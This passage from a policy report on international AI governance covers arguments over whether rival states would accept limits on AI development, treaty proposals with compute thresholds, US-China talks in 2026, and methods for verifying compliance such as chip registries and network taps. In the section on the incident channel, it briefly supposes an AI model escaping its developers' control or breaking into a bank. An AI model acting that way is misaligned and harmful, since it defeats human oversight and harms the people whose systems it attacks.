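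Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, but leave open whether states should try it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. This would make racing alone less attractive, even if states didn't trust each other. But it works only if each government believes the threat. If data centers become well protected against hackers, a missile strike may be the only threat left.

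### Koonin's case against a global regime

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes one of the fullest recent arguments that rival states would not cooperate. Koonin, a physicist who once oversaw science at the US Energy Department, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders. But he argues, for three reasons, that they cannot restrain the development of more capable AI worldwide.

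The first is that nobody could check compliance. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants, count uranium and detect test explosions. A biological weapons program is harder to find, but it may still need suspicious DNA sequences, large trials or a vaccination campaign. Koonin considers AI harder to detect than either. Companies sell the chips, researchers publish the methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers would look just like weather forecasting from outside. He adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to control too, because it reduces the expertise needed to make them and can design sequences that existing screening might miss.

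Koonin's example does not show that frontier development is invisible. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take about 6.6×10^24 operations, which is below the thresholds in both California and the EU. A run of 10^26 operations would need about fifteen times as many chips, and researchers have used satellite images to measure the Huawei site at Horinger, which is larger still. Koonin is right that an outsider who can see a building full of chips still doesn't know what they are computing, and his argument will get stronger as training gets cheaper.

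The second reason is self-interest. Koonin compares AI agreements with the climate agreements made in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, after which governments missed their targets, revised them or withdrew. Cutting emissions costs particular industries money now, while the benefits come later and go to everyone. He expects an AI agreement to be harder still to keep, because a country that holds back gives up military power as well as income. He writes that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". He also thinks a treaty would bind the wrong countries, the democracies, because outsiders can see whether a democracy complies but cannot see inside an authoritarian state's research program.

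The rule that states comply when they give up little by doing so is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much they would give up under an AI agreement. One country's emissions barely affect its own climate, so it loses little by cheating on a climate agreement. A state that built an uncontrollable AI would suffer the catastrophe itself, so once its leaders believed the risk was substantial, they would give up little by holding back compared with what they risked by going ahead. Koonin also leaves out the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded even though it required producers to give up a profitable product. His point about authoritarian secrecy is the hardest to answer. Such secrecy is a good reason not to sign an agreement that depends on trust, but it is also a reason for democracies to insist on inspection.

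His third reason is that people want what AI can do. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons without losing much that their citizens would miss, but restraining AI might slow progress in cancer diagnosis, farming, weather forecasting and education. Koonin therefore expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose restraint, and he doubts that any government could resist them for long. He acknowledges public hostility to AI in the United States but says it concerns surveillance, bias and jobs rather than whether the country should lead in development.

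This objection is strong against a long ban but weak against licensing. Medicines are at least as popular as AI, and Americans have accepted drug approval for almost 90 years. A hospital that needs a working model can use one that examiners have approved. Koonin's reading of public opinion also looks less certain than it did when he published in June, because voters in a later poll wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

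Koonin still wants American developers to keep detailed records for a government supervisor. He also supports more protection for critical infrastructure and public funding for research into how models work. He wants the United States to stay in the lead, and calls any rule that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". He would seek narrow international agreements on the worst uses. In another Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson draws nearly the opposite conclusion and calls for a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

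### What the treaty proposals would forbid

People who want an international agreement differ most over what it should prohibit. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published from 2023 on and found several that classify AI training by the number of operations it uses. One, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory exceed 10^23 operations and would forbid anyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also proposed a joint laboratory, but set the threshold at 10^24.

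MIRI's draft agreement has no such laboratory, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable with the same amount of compute. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so no member could legally repeat its training. People could keep using existing models.

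Other proposals would allow development to continue under supervision. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries, much as aviation authorities audit one another's safety systems. Each country would license its own developers to a common standard. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggested a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the details to later protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol requiring binding cuts in 1987.

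| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would join | How it would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 operations, and research toward superintelligence | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | In stages that build up to the full agreement |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Development that poses an "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist | As many states as possible | A general convention, with details later |
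| Trager and colleagues | AI development that breaks common standards | States whose own regulators meet the standards | Willing states certify one another and limit trade with the rest |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Continuing a project that auditors find unacceptably risky | States with AI safety institutes | Audits by the existing institutes |
| Koonin | A few uses, such as designing biological weapons | Democracies and some authoritarian states | One narrow agreement at a time |

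The proposals that would do most to prevent a catastrophe are also the hardest to start. MIRI's proposal needs both the United States and China from the outset. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist, and concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. China, too, would have reason to hesitate, because it would be accepting a freeze while it had far fewer chips. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

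Certification fits licensing best. A group of countries could start it without China, because each member would agree only to license its own developers, and limits on trade would give outsiders a reason to join later. But it would not stop a determined outsider, and it requires a few important countries to have licensing laws already. Koonin's narrow agreements are the easiest to reach, since few governments want anyone to use AI to make nerve gas. They would not prevent a developer from losing control of a general-purpose model, because they do not restrict its training.

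A halt also has to end at some point. The halt MIRI proposes might last decades, and governments are unlikely to accept that without knowing who would decide when it is safe to resume. Negotiators could agree on a fixed first period, during which a new organization would define the conditions for resuming.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the four largest American laboratories endorsed slower development, and AI company leaders took their appeal to the United Nations. Trump rejected global control there, calling it a "globalist scheme", but his officials were negotiating with China at the same time. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

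Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House had said that both sides would use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

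The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz notes that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it or what a warning would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had still not said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An alert could still help without an agreed response. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack.

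Describing the American aims in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

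China has been more supportive of international rules in its public statements. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. In November reporters asked the ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles. China could well make the same complaint about certification by a group of willing countries.

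Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules, but it is unclear what those rules would require. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

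Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers many more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither promise comes with inspections. The new promise is close to the kind of narrow agreement that Koonin recommends.

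The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the separate dialogue session planned for November, so it is unclear whether the session took place. The known results of three months of diplomacy are an incident channel without public rules, a plan to compare testing methods and a promise about military decisions, and none of these restrains developers in either country.

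### Will rivals stay out?

No state has yet accepted a limit on AI development, so the premise that rivals will not join such an agreement has been true so far. President Trump, whose country leads in AI, has rejected the idea twice in three months. A treaty that caps training looks very unlikely while he is in office, possibly until January 2029, unless something frightens him or his advisers into changing course.

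In 2026 the open refusal came from Washington, although skeptics have usually expected China to be the obstacle. This is only weak evidence that China would agree to restraint. China is behind, so it would gain from anything that slowed American laboratories, and it can call for cooperation without giving anything up. It has not publicly offered to admit inspectors to its data centers or accept a cap on training. An American proposal with real inspections would quickly show whether China was serious, but no American government has made one.

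The premise that rival states would not agree to restraint is a much weaker argument against licensing at home. The United States began approving releases, and China began reviewing chatbots, without any promise from the other. Each government had its own reasons, such as hacking for the United States and political control for China. Rivals' behavior matters more for a license that covers training or internal research, because such a license reduces a state's lead more.

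The game suggests that governments can restrain themselves without liking each other, but only if they believe the danger is real. A serious accident or convincing test results could change that belief quickly, which makes the planned exchange on testing more useful than it sounds. If Chinese examiners found the same dangerous behavior in Chinese models that American examiners had found in American ones, the two governments would at least be estimating the same risk.

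Trust is harder to build, and the incident channel offers an early test of it. If an American or Chinese model escapes and the government responsible reports it promptly despite the embarrassment, its rival will have some reason to believe later reports. Hiding the escape would have the opposite effect. But a few honest reports would hardly make either government 69 percent sure that the other had no secret training run. Each would also need some way to inspect the other's data centers.

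## How compliance with an international agreement could be checked

Counting the chips in a data center is fairly easy once the owner lets inspectors in, but they also have to find out what the chips are computing and whether the owner has more elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer ran the computations it declared, that those computations followed the rules, that the declared data centers ran nothing else, and that the country has no large undeclared ones. A government that wanted to cheat would pick whichever check was easiest to get around, so a system that does three of them very well can still fail if the fourth is weak.

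The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as frontier training. Inspectors would check compliance with most rules in much the same way, by establishing which models, data and code a developer used and then testing them against the agreement's requirements. They could confirm in this way that a model had passed a safety test, but not that the test was a good one.

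### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. In principle, each could cover all four checks, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What goes in | What the inspector learns | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that chips sign of their own work | Whether the work matched the declaration and the rules | Models, data and code | Early versions on sale, probably not secure enough |
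| Network taps | Data moving between chips or in and out of a site | Whether the data fits the declared work | The data itself | Designs and early experiments |
| Sensors and repeated work | Power use and similar readings, plus samples of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Models, data and code | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Reports of violations | Everything outside an agreed scope | Could start soon |
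| Interviews | Employees' answers | Admissions and contradictions | Everything outside an agreed list of questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | Whatever the agencies find | Only what the other state can protect | In use already |

Security features in chips can help inspectors check how the chips are used. A chip with these features starts only with approved system software, which records each job and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an inspector and a developer run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The inspector learns only whether the test was passed and never sees the developer's model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic.

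Checking is difficult because the country under inspection may have designed the chips and keeps them in its own buildings. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features several times. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A tamper-resistant counter of a chip's operations would suit a compute threshold best, but no working prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would need four more years to spread widely. If the work began now, the counters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

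Network taps are separate devices, so engineers can add them to existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting them on every cable between a data center and the outside world. Each tap turns the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints that anyone with the data can recompute but nobody can turn back into the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator must feed the matching data into a secure facility that checks it against the rules. If the operator has changed the data, its hashes won't match the inspector's. A glass splitter also sends the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.

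With this arrangement, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device would monitor the results leaving a site rather than the computation inside. Taps that covered all the traffic between chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

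Sensors work more like an electricity meter. If the jobs an operator has declared would use only 70 percent of the power its chips used, the operator has to account for the rest. Inspectors would also repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, to see whether the results match. These measurements are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error. Sensors therefore suit the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a lot of computing.

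The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centers. A whistleblower program could let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so they would recognize a lie. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder to silence employees. Interviews could also expose a violation that nobody meant to report, because a large group struggles to keep a false story consistent. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's cooperation, though other governments may find that evidence hard to check.

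These methods have long histories in arms control and ordinary regulation, but nobody can say how often they would catch a determined state. An engineer in an authoritarian country who reports a secret project risks much more than losing a job. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything, although people will still be needed to build the data centers.

### What inspectors could do without new chips

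In a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for the lack of technology that doesn't exist yet. Under their low-tech plan, owners would register every AI chip and its location. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and check the identity of a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to move chips out unnoticed. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites, and governments could keep track of the hundreds or thousands of experts able to work on a secret project.

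The plan focuses on chips because searching for secret data centers is less reliable. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centers hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Inspectors can also limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry written answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The operator might have to give up services such as video generation, which also need fast connections. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and make sure they stayed off.

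Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip registry and visual satellite monitoring would each take less than a year to set up. Joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data center would take up to two years. Chips whose location can be verified by how quickly they respond to distant servers would take two to four years, and a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and can enforce changing rules would take two to five. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates. The estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so each mechanism would take longer under ordinary political conditions.

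### Experiments in 2026

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a system that combines network taps, random checks and guarded testing rooms, and surveys the experiments under way. The engineering company Amodo Design has compared types of network tap and run a first test of wiping a machine's memory in a way an outsider can confirm. Two other researchers built an AI system that infers from a machine's power and memory use whether it is training a model or running one.

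Cankaya has also shown, for a small language model, that software can reproduce the output of an AI chip exactly, including its rounding errors. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so without exact reproduction an honest operator's results could look false, and a dishonest operator could blame rounding for a real discrepancy.

None of these experiments tests a complete system in a working data center. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Baker and colleagues list research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading approach and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods. Even at the top of that range, the total is about 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of Huawei's Horinger site.

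Once a system exists, checking declared work should not take many inspectors. If a fraction *p* of an operator's records is false and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 checks, an inspector has a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed is the same whether the operator has a million records or a billion.

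Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Cheating can cause a fingerprint mismatch, but so can a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation and will deter nobody if they accept every excuse, so the parties need to decide in advance how an inquiry will proceed. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause of the data center and partial penalties.

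### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

Verification can be far from perfect and still deter cheating, provided that the penalties are large and believable. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, but loses that gain and suffers a penalty S if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − *d*)G > *d*S, so detection deters cheating once *d* exceeds G/(G + S). The chance of detection must exceed 50 percent if the penalty equals the gain, but only 25 percent if the penalty is three times the gain.

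Inspectors are also more likely to find a hidden project the longer it runs. If they have a 50 percent chance of finding it each year, the chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The table applies the same yearly chance to projects of different lengths.

| Length of hidden project | Chance it stays hidden | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 83% | 4.8 times the gain |
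| 6 months | 71% | 2.4 times the gain |
| 1 year | 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 3 years | 12.5% | One seventh of the gain |

A secret nuclear weapons program usually takes years, but a frontier training run can take about 100 days. A state that already had the chips and a trained team could finish one before inspectors had much chance to notice. Inspectors would do better to look for the earlier steps that take longer, such as buying the chips and constructing the data center.

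The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovery each year is independent of earlier years, which is too optimistic. A project that inspectors missed in its first year is probably well hidden, so they are more likely to miss it again. Suppose half of all secret projects face a 90 percent yearly chance of discovery and the other half face a 10 percent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 50 percent, but about 36 percent of the projects would remain undiscovered after three years.

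Deterrence fails if one success is decisive. When G is enormous, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating, G/(G + S), approaches 1, and no realistic inspection system detects almost everything. The penalty may disappear too, since a state that had gained military dominance could ignore sanctions. Even a state that expects to be caught may cheat if it can keep what it has built, because cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than *d*S. Cheating therefore has to be detected early enough for other governments to stop the project, and the Megaspeed case suggests they may be slow to act on what they know.

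Fear of a catastrophe reduces G, which makes deterrence easier. The most dangerous case is a government convinced both that AI will bring dominance and that it can control what it builds. Inspections are unlikely to deter such a government, although they might still warn its rivals.

### The gaps that remain

Hidden data centers are the largest gap in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that outsiders can find most sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. If a state is actively hiding a site, inspectors can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites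 than this published research suggests.

Records of chip sales help but are incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. Those could include a cluster much larger than the 29,000 H100s that a 100-day frontier run needs, though missing records don't mean that anyone has hidden the chips.

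How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but less than three days to pass the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A ban at the lower level needs much better detection than a license requirement for frontier training.

Detection gets harder every year as compute needs fall. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a 100-day training run that needs 29,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 about seven months from now, and could then fit in a site that satellites might miss. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest models while governments prepare defenses against capabilities that will later take much less compute to reach. MIRI's proposed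 limits on research into more efficient algorithms would slow the fall in compute needs, but they would be hard to check. Much of this research uses too little computing for heat-sensing satellites or chip monitoring to detect, so inspectors would depend mainly on people telling them about it.

Secrecy is as much a political problem as a technical one. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so two rivals might well exchange lists of data centers. They will be far more reluctant to give anyone access to their models and training methods, which a spy could copy and use at once. Monitoring equipment might also contain hidden tools for espionage or sabotage. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.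 This is a good reason to prefer designs where each side checks the other's equipment with its own.

### Does verification have to come first?

Governments have signed agreements they could not fully check, and some have added inspections later, as they did with nuclear power. They have also limited agreements to activities they could check. For example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections.

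AI agreements could grow in the same way, with more verification in place before each stricter promise. The exchange of testing methods that American and Chinese officials have discussed needs no inspectors. Governments could next declare their largest data centers, which satellites can already help to confirm. A promise to license the biggest training runs would need a chip registry, visits and access to staff. A low cap on all training would need most of the six verification layers working well before it took effect, because a state that honored the cap while its rival secretly broke it could suffer a permanent loss.

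Research on verification has to start well before any agreement. A serious accident could make governments willing to negotiate within weeks, but engineers would need years to develop and test secure chips. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then having the best available attackers try to defeat the prototypes before manufacturing in large numbers. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification can encourage governments to reach an agreement, as it has in the past.

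A government could do much of this work without a foreign partner. An American licensing agency would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and whether developers report their training runs honestly. It could therefore test registries, taps and random checks on domestic companies, which are easier to inspect than a rival state. The Chinese government could do the same with its own developers. The two governments could then test each other's equipment on a small data center that holds nothing secret, and learn how often the equipment raises false alarms before either has to rely on it.
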